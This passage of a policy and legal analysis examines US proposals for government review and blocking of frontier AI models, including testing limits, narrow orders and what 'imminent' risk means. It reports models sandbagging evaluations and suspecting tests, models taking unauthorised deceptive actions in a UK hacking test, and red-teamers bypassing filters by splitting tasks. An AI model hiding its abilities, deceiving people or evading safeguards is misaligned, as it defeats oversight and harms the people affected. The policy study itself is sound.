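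"State-of-the-art" also compares a model with its rivals rather than with a fixed level of danger. Suppose the best model in August scores 80 on a hacking test, which worries officials. By December the best model scores 95, and a dozen companies have models that score 80. If the term means close to the current best, it doesn't cover those dozen models, although each can do what worried officials in August. If it means at least as good as August's best model, it covers all of them and will soon cover nearly every new model. The Center for American Progress describes frontier models as ones that "match or exceed" today's most advanced models, and calls this a moving benchmark. This description is the centre's own, not the framework's text.

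A moving standard is defensible if the order aims to give defenders a head start, as Ferren understands it to. A new model may find flaws that no earlier tool could. If defenders use it first and repair those flaws, a second model of equal ability is less dangerous when it arrives six months later. But this depends on people installing the repairs, and many don't. If a water plant has not updated its software since August, an equally capable model released in December is just as dangerous to it, even if that model ranks only twelfth by then.

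The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. Axios reported that the framework explicitly exempts open models from restrictions once they have been released. That makes sense because nobody can recall the copies, but it doesn't justify skipping a review before an American company publishes a model's weights, which is the last time a review could make a difference. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, noted that the exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. A voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over their developers anyway. Some American developers of open models were unhappy because they feared that customers would prefer closed models that the government appeared to have approved.

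*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Companies at the August meeting could not photograph the final version. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

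Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, sued for the text on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The first 132 pages of records that the government released were almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found on the central questions, including the framework itself. The grounds for withholding the framework include an exemption for national security (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). That exemption protects only properly classified information, so the government's position in October is hard to reconcile with what Constantin reported in August.

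Most of the other records identify trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest record is dated June 25, more than a month before the framework was finished, so officials were treating some models as covered before a final document specified which ones were.

Critics from different camps dislike the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" cannot govern such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told Nolan that the arrangement looked more arbitrary and burdensome than anything from the Biden administration.

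Nguyen is more favourable, arguing that only the laboratories can see what their newest models do, so the government needs access before it can define the danger sensibly. Nguyen adds that companies may be more open in a voluntary arrangement than under threat of punishment. This is a good argument for early access. It also suggests that officials should not attach a blocking power to the category until they have learned from that access where to draw the line.

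### What a developer can know in advance

A developer can plan its training compute and forecast fairly accurately how well the model will predict text, but particular abilities are much harder to forecast. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the legal research institute LawAI, notes that people may not know what a frontier model can do even immediately after it is developed. Later changes can also add abilities. Nguyen gives the example of a model that looks unremarkable when tested alone but becomes a potent hacking tool once connected to other software and real networks.

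In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argues that a developer should be able to predict whether the government will review its model before training ends. De Mooy points out that export rules have long published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods secret.

The comparison is limited because a developer can't choose a model's score on a hacking test the way an engineer chooses the length of a key. Even if the ability threshold were fully public, a developer couldn't know before training whether a model would cross it. The developer could, however, run the test itself once the model was good enough to be worth testing, and repeat it during training. De Mooy's other suggestion, a public screen based on compute or capability followed by classified tests, would give earlier warning, but it would miss efficient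 models if the screen used compute.

Officials have sensible reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on known questions, and a detailed list of worrying attacks would help attackers. But officials could still describe publicly the kind of ability that counts, such as taking control of a corporate network of a stated size without human help, while keeping the test networks secret.

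A developer outside the briefings currently knows whether it plans to keep its weights private, and it can compare its model with those already on sale. But it cannot run the classified benchmark or see its rivals' unreleased models, so it cannot know what the state of the art will be when it launches. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies the White House had not briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to take part.

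A developer can ask the government, but the answer may come late. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release, and that a company's own employees would have limited access to the model during the review. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that developers consider whether to allow up to 30 extra days in their release schedules.

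### How well tests sort models

Even if officials published a clear description of the ability, they would still need a test that could detect it, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is not encouraging.

In biology, models' scores on written tests have been a poor guide to how much they help beginners in a laboratory. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) compared models with expert virologists on difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions matched to each expert's speciality. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether models of that generation helped novices in a real laboratory, randomly assigning 153 participants to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with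 about 7% of those without it.

A law covering models that can help a novice with such work would therefore have covered o3 if officials had relied on the written test, but probably not if they had relied on the trial. However, so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a fairly large effect, and it provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The trial ran in the summer of 2025 and its results appeared the following February, so nobody could repeat it within a 30-day review.

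Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the model sometimes said it suspected it was being tested. This does not show that the model hid any ability. But a model that can recognise one kind of test may well recognise others, and then a low score could mean either that it can't do the task or that it didn't try.

Older evidence suggests that models can hide their abilities in tests. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test and told them, in accompanying documents, that developers would remove the arithmetic skills of any model that scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. Testers can sometimes recover hidden abilities by training a model further. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked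 Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and found that further training on a few good examples often brought the abilities back. For testers to use this method, a statute would have to require developers to let them train the model as well as question it.

The conditions of a test also affect its result. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access during hacking tests and switched off some of their safeguards. Nolan reported that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute might have seen none of this if it had left the safeguards on or withheld internet access. Realistic tests can reveal abilities that confined tests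 miss, but they can also harm people who never agreed to take part.

Testers can disagree even about whether two models have the same ability. Anthropic showed that rival models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report on Fable, and Ferren notes that researchers have reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about vulnerabilities with open-weight systems. Both findings count against singling out one company's model. But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a program of several million lines, so two models could do equally well at the first task and very differently at the second. A fair comparison would have to give each model the same code, tools, hints and computing time.

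### A good test applied to 200 models

If dangerous models were rare, even a test much better than these would flag more harmless models than dangerous ones. Suppose officials test 200 models, 4 of them dangerous, with a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 95% of safe ones. It would flag about 10 safe models and about 4 dangerous ones.

- Of the 4 dangerous models, it flags 4 × 0.90 = 3.6 on average.
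- Of the 196 safe models, it flags 196 × 0.05 = 9.8.

It flags about 13 models, of which fewer than 4 are dangerous. An official who blocked every flagged model would be wrong nearly three times out of four. If the errors are independent, there is also a 34% chance (1 − 0.9^4) that at least one dangerous model passes.

Officials could retest the flagged models with a second test of the same quality, or use compute as a first filter and test only the 20 largest models. Suppose those 20 include 3 of the 4 dangerous ones.

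| Method | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test of all 200 | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% | 0.4 |
| Second test of flagged models | 3.2 | 0.5 | 87% | 0.8 |
| One test of the largest 20 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 76% | 1.3 |

Both methods spare most of the safe models, but both miss more of the dangerous ones. The second row is also too optimistic, because it assumes the two tests' errors are unrelated. A model that hides its skill in one test will probably hide it in the next, and a harmless model that knows a lot about computer security may alarm both sets of testers.

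How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged model. If officials only examine it more closely, finding three or four dangerous models may be worth nine or ten unnecessary examinations. If a flag were enough to block a model, the same test would take nine or ten harmless products off the market. An ability test is therefore much easier to justify as a way to choose which models to examine than as a way to decide which ones to block.

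The example also assumes that officials know how accurate the test is. To measure that, they would need a good number of models whose real abilities they had already established some other way, and for the most dangerous abilities there are few or none. If the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot check it even for obvious mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on developers for money. Because their money comes from the government, including the Defense Department, of which the NSA is part, they would be better placed to resist pressure from a developer than from the officials whose test they were checking.

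## Limiting an order to certain versions, users and uses

Every test of a model covers one set-up, with particular filters switched on and particular tools attached. If only one set-up is dangerous, officials may be able to block it and leave the others available. The FRONTIER Act would allow such orders, though it would also extend an order to some models that the secretary never named. How narrow an order is depends on what counts as the same model and on what the developer can switch off separately.

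### One set of weights, several products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share their weights and differ only in the programs that run around them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a probe (a small program that reads the model's internal calculations) checks for signs of hacking while Fable works on a request. It passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. Mythos runs without this filter. At launch, Anthropic also planned a third version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry filters removed and the hacking filters left on.

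When a request to Fable is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Customers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal by default, though they can arrange for Opus 4.8 to answer. An order against Opus 4.8 would therefore also affect Fable users whose blocked requests it answers.

The filters greatly limit what users can do. In a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off wrote a fully working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers Fable about as good at hacking as Opus, because Fable's filters send hacking requests to Opus. An official who tested the weights without the filters would see about ten times the success rate that an ordinary user would get without a jailbreak.

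Instructions also change a model's behaviour. Developers usually put standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of every conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the versions it released in September, reports tests with harmful requests in seven languages. The model avoided helping 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the one from Anthropic's public app. Anthropic used the same weights and left out its production filters in both tests.

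The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by its training, which Fable and Mythos share, so an order that named only Mythos 5 would probably also cover Fable 5 unless the secretary limited it. Even specialists can misunderstand how the two are related. Alex Stamos, the security executive who organised an open letter against the June order, described Fable in an interview as a version that Anthropic had retrained to refuse offensive work (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). If that were right, there would be two sets of weights, and an order against Fable might not cover Mythos.

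### Limits on users, uses and channels

Section 8(a)(3) of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the secretary limit an order by user, purpose or channel of access, or make it depend on a safeguard. An order limited to certain people works only if the developer knows who its users are. The bill would allow an order against all foreign nationals, because it permits limits by "categories of persons". Such an order could easily end in another total shutdown like June's. Every order must include a timeline for compliance, so the secretary could give a company a few weeks to build identity checks. But the bill sets no minimum period, so the secretary could also demand compliance the same evening.

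An approved list is easier to apply, because the developer can check a limited number of organisations in advance and keep everyone else out. Commerce used such a list when it partly restored Mythos 5 in late June. By September Anthropic was admitting life scientists to Mythos 5.1 through a verification programme, and it planned to do the same for security professionals. These programmes are designed to identify users with a legitimate need, so they would help less with a ban based on citizenship. An approved list also excludes harmless users who have not yet been checked.

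The developer can't leave this checking to the model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than another recent model, Claude Opus 5, to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. There is much less public evidence about how well developers check identities than about how well their filters work.

An order could instead forbid one purpose, such as hacking, and allow everything else. To comply, the developer would have to monitor what people ask. Anthropic keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Keeping this traffic makes a purpose limit more practical but reduces customers' privacy somewhat.

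A developer can't tell from monitoring why somebody wants to find a flaw, so it needs another way to distinguish defenders from attackers. Fable 5.1 lets people search source code for flaws but blocks searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that companies ship to customers. Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. But the rule also blocks a hospital from checking software it has bought, and it lets an attacker search any program whose source code is public.

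Limits on channels are the easiest to carry out. Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Claude Security, but only vetted users can use Mythos 5.1 directly. An order could close direct access to the model and leave this defensive tool running. But if two channels offer the same abilities, closing one will mostly move people to the other.

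The bill's definition of deployment excludes giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so an order that suspended only deployment would let outside testers keep looking for weaknesses in the filters. If the order also suspended development, they might have to stop.

### Making access depend on a safeguard

The secretary could allow a model to stay online only while a specified filter is running. Officials could easily check compliance, but the order might prevent improvements to the filter. In June, Commerce acted after researchers got Fable to identify flaws in code. By September, Anthropic was deliberately letting Fable 5.1's users look for flaws in source code because it judged that this helped defenders more than attackers. If an order had required the June filter, Anthropic would have needed the secretary's permission for that change.

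An order could instead require a filter that passes a stated test, leaving the developer free to improve its methods. The test would have to resemble what a determined attacker does. In June the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak within a few hours that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, its testers sometimes got the model to take several steps of an attack, though they could not reliably complete long tasks. Anthropic published these as interim results, and the institute warned that the time it had needed did not measure the safeguards' relative strength.

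Testers hired by Anthropic found Fable 5.1's filters hard to bypass directly. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

But in ten cases Trajectory Labs' testers split a forbidden task into pieces that Anthropic's rules allow, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small utility. Four of these cases ended in a working exploit after a weaker AI model supplied the critical steps. A test that counted only exploits written entirely by Fable would record all four as successes for the filter. Anthropic argues that the weaker model could probably have produced comparable results without Fable's help. If so, the filter still withheld the abilities that made Fable unusual, even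 though the testers got working exploits.

A filter's high success rate per attempt can also be too reassuring. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts at a dangerous task, and each attempt is independent.

- An attacker who tries 100 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.
- If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the probability falls to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%.
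- With ten such accounts, it is back at 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that fails once will often fail again and one that works once may keep working. Still, an order that required only the filter would leave out the account checks that make repeated attempts difficult.

Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to turn into an attack and how easy they are to find. An order could use similar scores to require repairs only for serious jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so officials would need to check the scores themselves before relying on them.

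### Whether the secretary must choose the narrow order

Section 8(a)(3) allows an order to apply to part of a model's use, but does not require the secretary to choose the narrowest order that would remove the danger. The rule on ending orders partly makes up for this, because the secretary must lift an order to the extent that the restricted activity would not present an imminent catastrophic risk.

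If the secretary barred all foreign nationals from Fable, Anthropic could ask for an exception for hospitals in allied countries, arguing that their access creates no such risk. That argument is stronger than any it could make under the export rules in June. The secretary could reply that an account in a hospital's name might belong to someone else, and the order would stay in force during the dispute.

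Congress could require the secretary to use the least restrictive order that deals with the danger, but this would achieve little if the developer could only switch everything off. Congress could therefore also extend the shutdown duty in the AI Kill Switch Act to require that developers be able to close a single channel, or limit access to a list of verified users, within a day. Building these controls would cost developers some money even if no order ever came, but a narrow order would be much more likely to affect only its intended targets.

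### The people an order binds

An order under section 8(d) of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, as well as anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. Amazon runs Anthropic's models on its own servers for some customers, so an order against Anthropic would bind Amazon once Amazon knew of it. A user who gets access to a model with a false identity is probably not acting in concert with the developer, because the user has deceived the developer.

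The wording resembles the federal rule on injunctions, which courts have long applied only to people who help the party under the injunction. In Alemite v. Staff (1930), a federal appeals court refused to punish a former employee of a company under an injunction for independently infringing the same patent. If courts read the FRONTIER Act the same way, an engineer could leave a blocked developer and build a similar model elsewhere without violating the order.

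### Modified and derived models

By default, an order covers modified versions of the named model, but it may not cover other versions the developer saved at different stages of training. For testing, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Such a version may be more dangerous than the final model, but if the developer made it first, it is not a modification of the final model, and the secretary would have to name it separately.

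A separate clause covers later models trained "in substantial part" on the blocked model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Suppose the secretary blocks a model with 300 billion weights that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and three things happen next:

| Case | Did it take more than 10^26 operations? | Does the order cover the model? | Does the order bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
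| The developer compresses the blocked model | Yes, because the original training counts | Yes | Yes |
| The developer trains a small model on the blocked model's answers | No | Yes, if the answers are a "substantial part" of the training | Yes |
| An unconnected company trains the same small model | No | Yes, on the same condition | No |

The compressed copy is the simplest case, because the bill mentions quantization as a form of modification. If the developer stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, the file shrinks from 600 to 150 gigabytes, but the order still covers it.

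Suppose the small model has 8 billion weights. The developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text and then on 2 billion tokens of the blocked model's answers about hacking. The training takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the threshold. An order can still cover the model, because the clause uses the term "any model" where other parts of the section use "frontier model".

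It is much less clear whether the answers are a "substantial part" of the training, a phrase the bill doesn't define. They make up about one token in 7,500, yet nearly all of the small model's hacking skill may come from them. If a court counted tokens, a developer could easily stay outside the clause. If it asked where the dangerous ability came from, someone might have to retrain the model without the answers and compare the two versions.

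The bill's definition of catastrophic risk makes this case harder, because it covers only harm involving a frontier model. Read literally, it means that a model below the compute threshold can never present such a risk. The secretary must lift any part of an order that restricts something without such a risk, so the developer could demand that the order be lifted for its small model. A court would probably reject this reading, because it would leave the clause on derived models with little effect. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) does not mention derived models, so it would not help the court. Congress could solve the problem by extending the definition to harm involving derived models.

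The clause would not cover the small model if the developer finished it the day before the order, and the secretary could not name it in a separate order because it is below the threshold. A developer that expected an order could therefore train a small copy first. But the clause also covers harmless models by default, so a developer that trained a customer-service model on the blocked model's polite replies after the order would need an exception, even if the new model contained no knowledge of hacking.

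The unconnected company's model may be just as dangerous as the developer's, and it fits the same description. But the order does not cover the company, which is not an affiliate or a successor and did not act in concert with the developer. The secretary could not issue a separate order against it either, because its model is too small. Extending the order to everybody who uses the blocked model's answers would cover the company, but it would also bind people who did not know where their training data came from.

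### Published weights

If a developer has published a model's weights, an order can still stop it from hosting the model, improving it or publishing a stronger version. The order can also bind a company that helps the developer distribute the weights. But it cannot reach independent copies, so an order is far more effective just before publication.

The bill does not guarantee officials that chance. A developer that releases a model's weights would have to publish a report on the model, because the bill counts the release as a substantial modification. But according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the developer could publish the report "before or when" it deploys the model, so the report and the weights could appear together. The largest developers would have a licensed verifier who might warn the secretary earlier. To cover the others, Congress could require notice a few weeks before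 anyone publishes a frontier model's weights.

Foreign open models make control even harder. On June 16, four days after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM 5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use them. Stamos told Hendrix that the model was too large for ordinary home computers but cheap to run through hosting companies, including American ones. The US government could in principle regulate those companies. But an order against Z.ai under the FRONTIER Act would probably not bind them, because they can download and run the model without working with Z.ai. If GLM 5.2 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the secretary could not issue such an order.

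The benefit of blocking an American model depends on how much better it is than the models anyone can download for free. Stamos put GLM 5.2, one of the free models, only a few percentage points behind Opus 4.8 on many coding tasks, though nobody had yet published tests of GLM 5.2's hacking ability. If the gap in hacking is similarly small, blocking Fable while its filters work would deprive attackers of little that they couldn't get from a free model. Blocking Mythos would deprive them of much more, given its score on the Firefox test.

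That advantage may not last long. By September, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 wrote working exploits in 52.4% of attempts on the Firefox test, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8 in June. If open models improve at a similar pace, an order against a model like Mythos might give defenders only months to repair their systems.

Orders may also make open models more popular. Stamos cited advice from the security engineer Niels Provos that companies should keep an open model as a backup in case the government suddenly cuts off an American service. adakonig argues in *The Wrong Lever* that tighter control of hosted models pushes people towards weights that no order can recall, and points to the release of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Neither gives figures on how many users have switched. A backup would reduce the harm an overbroad order does to the companies it affects.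 But attackers can also switch to open models, and then no developer's filters would block their requests.

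## What danger must be shown before a model is blocked

Even an order that names exactly the intended model and users can be a mistake if the model posed no serious danger. US proposals require officials to show a danger before they act. The proposals differ in how much harm officials must show, what must cause it, how near it must be and how firmly officials must prove it. A test can be strict in one respect and loose in another. For example, the FRONTIER Act requires a much larger harm than the AI Kill Switch Act does, but a forecast of that harm is enough, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act requires that something has already gone wrong.

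### Five proposals compared

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, but has not promised to change the danger test. The table compares that test with those in the two House bills whose texts have been published, and with Mills's account of the American AI Security Act and Stan's account of the Senate negotiations.

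| Proposal | Size of harm | Causes | Nearness | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | A "present or impending" risk | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with reasons |
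| Anthropic's draft | The same figures | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control | A foreseeable and imminent risk | Commerce must convince a federal judge |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 deaths or $100 million for unintended conduct; no minimum for other incidents | Unintended conduct, resisting shutdown, concealment from monitoring, loss of control | The incident must have occurred | The Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that it occurred |
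| American AI Security Act | No figure reported | Use in cyberattacks or in making chemical, biological or radiological weapons | None reported | An NSA evaluation before release, with no veto reported |
| Senate draft | "Unsafe", with no public definition | Catastrophic risks; Cruz has mentioned biological and nuclear threats | Not public | Not public |

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. The FRONTIER Act copies that law's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. California uses the definition to decide what companies must plan for and disclose, so it makes sense to include remote possibilities, but the FRONTIER Act uses it to decide when the government can switch a model off.

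SB 53 covers hacking only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, but the FRONTIER Act also covers a model that helps people develop a "cyber weapon", a term the bill doesn't define. The term could include the exploits that defenders write to test their own systems, though the $1 billion threshold would exclude most of them.

Anthropic's leaked draft has a shorter list of dangers. The list is also shorter than the company's own from June, which included a fourth danger, the use of AI to speed up AI development, as Quartz (2026) reported. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the draft has provisions on AI-accelerated development. However, that danger is not among the reported grounds for blocking a model.

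Under the American AI Security Act, the test is only what a model could do, whether or not anyone is about to do it. That test is reasonable for deciding which models the NSA should examine. The Act's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, wanted developers to share dangerously capable models with the government and operators of critical infrastructure, according to his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). The same test would be far too loose for a veto, because nearly every strong programming model has some potential use in a cyberattack.

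The word attached to the Senate draft, "unsafe", would be even looser unless the final text defines it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed testing framework for relying on "severe risk" without defining it. It cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents that companies must report.

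### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Under the FRONTIER Act, the harm must arise from "a single incident". Suppose 100 criminals separately use the same model to attack 100 hospitals, and each attack seriously injures five patients. The model has contributed to 500 injuries, but no single incident comes near the threshold. The secretary would have to argue that the attacks formed one incident, which is hard if the criminals never met.

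The $1 billion must be damage to property or loss of it. Property includes intangible things, such as data, but not the value of shares. It is unclear whether lost business counts. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, much of it from interrupted work rather than broken machines. If an AI model caused the same outage, its developer could argue that the damage to property was well under $1 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by referring to "economic damages".

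Neither figure tells the secretary how likely the harm must be. The bill requires a "foreseeable and material risk", and "material" has no number attached. Compare two invented models:

- One has a 90% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 40 people and injures nobody else. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 × 40 = 36.
- The other has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000. The expected number is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.

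The secretary could not block the first model, however certain the attack became. The power to block the second depends on whether a 1% chance is material. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths probably should be, and a court might well agree, but the court would have to work this out for itself.

A threshold for predicted harm also limits officials less than the same threshold for actual harm. An official can sincerely predict 51 deaths that never happen, whereas a threshold of ten actual deaths can't be met until ten people have died. So the FRONTIER Act's figures may be easier to meet than the AI Kill Switch Act's, even though they are much higher.

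### A risk that is near and a harm that is not

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, is titled "Emergency orders addressing imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large damage. The harm itself therefore does not have to be imminent, although the title suggests that it does.

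Suppose a model can guide a small group through making a dangerous pathogen, and the group would need two years to buy equipment and learn the techniques. Any deaths would be two years away, but the risk of them is present as soon as the group can use the model, so the secretary can act at once.

On this reading, "imminent" excludes very little. It might exclude the danger from a model that a company plans to train in 2029, but it would not exclude a slow danger from a model already in use.

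A developer would argue that Congress can't have meant the word to lose its ordinary meaning. Courts normally follow a statute's own definition, and the Supreme Court did so in Digital Realty v. Somers (2018) even though the definition left out people whom the term would ordinarily cover. But in Bond v. United States (2014), the Court considered a term's ordinary meaning when interpreting its definition. Carol Anne Bond had spread chemicals on a rival's door and mailbox, and the rival suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The statutory definition of "chemical weapon" was broad enough to cover this, but the Court refused to apply it, partly because nobody would ordinarily describe what Bond did as chemical warfare.

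The rest of section 8 mostly supports the wider reading. Before issuing a provisional order, the secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to repair the problem, and can skip this step only if the risk is so imminent that there is no time for it. Some imminent risks must therefore leave time for notice and repair. Each order lasts only a short time, which fits better with a sudden emergency, but the secretary can renew a final order for as long as the risk remains.

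### How older safety laws use "imminent"

Inspectors and regulators have used imminent-hazard powers for decades, and courts have usually let them act well before harm is about to occur. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 lets an inspector order miners out of an area in "imminent danger", meaning a danger that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before the mine operator can remove it. In Freeman Coal (1974), a federal appeals court interpreted the same definition in an earlier act to mean that an accident must be likely at any moment, but not necessarily immediately. The commission that hears mine-safety cases later required some urgency, holding in Utah Power & Light (1991) that there must be a reasonable potential for death or serious injury within a short period.

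Under the law on transporting hazardous materials, a hazard is imminent if there is a substantial likelihood that it will cause serious harm before officials could finish the formal process for reducing the risk. In October 2016 the Transportation Department used this power to ban Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone from aircraft because its battery could catch fire. Americans had reported 96 overheating batteries among about 1.9 million recalled phones, roughly one in 20,000. The chance that any one phone would catch fire on any one flight was tiny, but a fire in the cabin could have terrible consequences.

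In Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA (1972), a pesticide case, the D.C. Circuit warned against limiting "imminent hazard" to "a concept of crisis". The court required only a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two that ordinary proceedings would take. In 1977 the health secretary declared phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood, an imminent hazard and suspended it. Patients had 90 days to switch to other treatments. In Forsham v. Califano, a federal judge in Washington declined to stop the suspension.

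The Supreme Court interpreted the wording closest to the FRONTIER Act's in Meghrig v. KFC Western (1996), a dispute over contaminated land. The waste law in that case covers an "imminent and substantial endangerment", which the Court said requires "a threat which is present now", even if the effects come later. The company lost because it had already cleaned up the land and was suing only to recover the cost. If judges approach AI in the same way, a danger that exists now will probably satisfy the FRONTIER Act, even if the attack would not happen until much later.

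The older mine and transport laws have a useful limit that the FRONTIER Act's definition of imminence lacks. The mine law compares the time until the accident with the time needed to remove the danger, and the transport law compares it with the length of the ordinary proceeding. In each case, the emergency power covers a period when nothing else would protect people.

Congress could require a substantial likelihood that the model would contribute to the harm before its developer could repair it. Anthropic restored Fable with a new classifier less than three weeks after the June order, so an official using this test would have had to explain what serious harm the model could contribute to in about that time. For biological weapons, the test would have to concern when the model gives the help rather than when people die. A repair can't take back instructions that an attacker has already collected,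 even if the attacker doesn't use them for two years.

### When rival models can do the same

The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". If Fable explains a software flaw that a public database describes in the same detail, the explanation doesn't count towards a catastrophic risk. The explanation still counts if the only other source is another foundation model, such as GPT-5.5.

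This weakens Anthropic's argument in June that rival models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Its other claim, that the flaws were already known, would help it more under the bill, but only if the public knew about them, not just the software's maker. Even then, a short public notice that a flaw exists does not provide working code to exploit it.

The drafters had a good reason not to count other models as public sources. Suppose four companies sell models that can all help someone disable a power grid. If rival models counted, each company could point to the other three, and the secretary could block none. Without that defence, however, the secretary could block one company's model and leave the rest on sale. That company would lose its customers, while the grid would remain almost as exposed.

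Evidence about rivals could still help a developer under the clause on weapons, which applies only if a model provides "assistance that is not publicly available". That clause omits the words about foundation models, and courts often assume that Congress means something by including words in one clause and omitting them from another. If anyone can download an open model that gives the same assistance, a developer could therefore argue that the assistance is publicly available.

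The government would reply that this reading allows the comparison that the exclusion was written to prevent. The developer would answer that the two clauses cover different things, since the exclusion concerns information, while assistance can include writing and debugging an attack program. Both readings are plausible, and the sponsors could settle this by using the same words in both clauses.

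The exclusion may also cover more information as people use AI. Once somebody posts a model's answer on an open website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, and the model's developer could cite it. Congress could prevent this by excluding only information that was public before the model's release.

### What officials must prove

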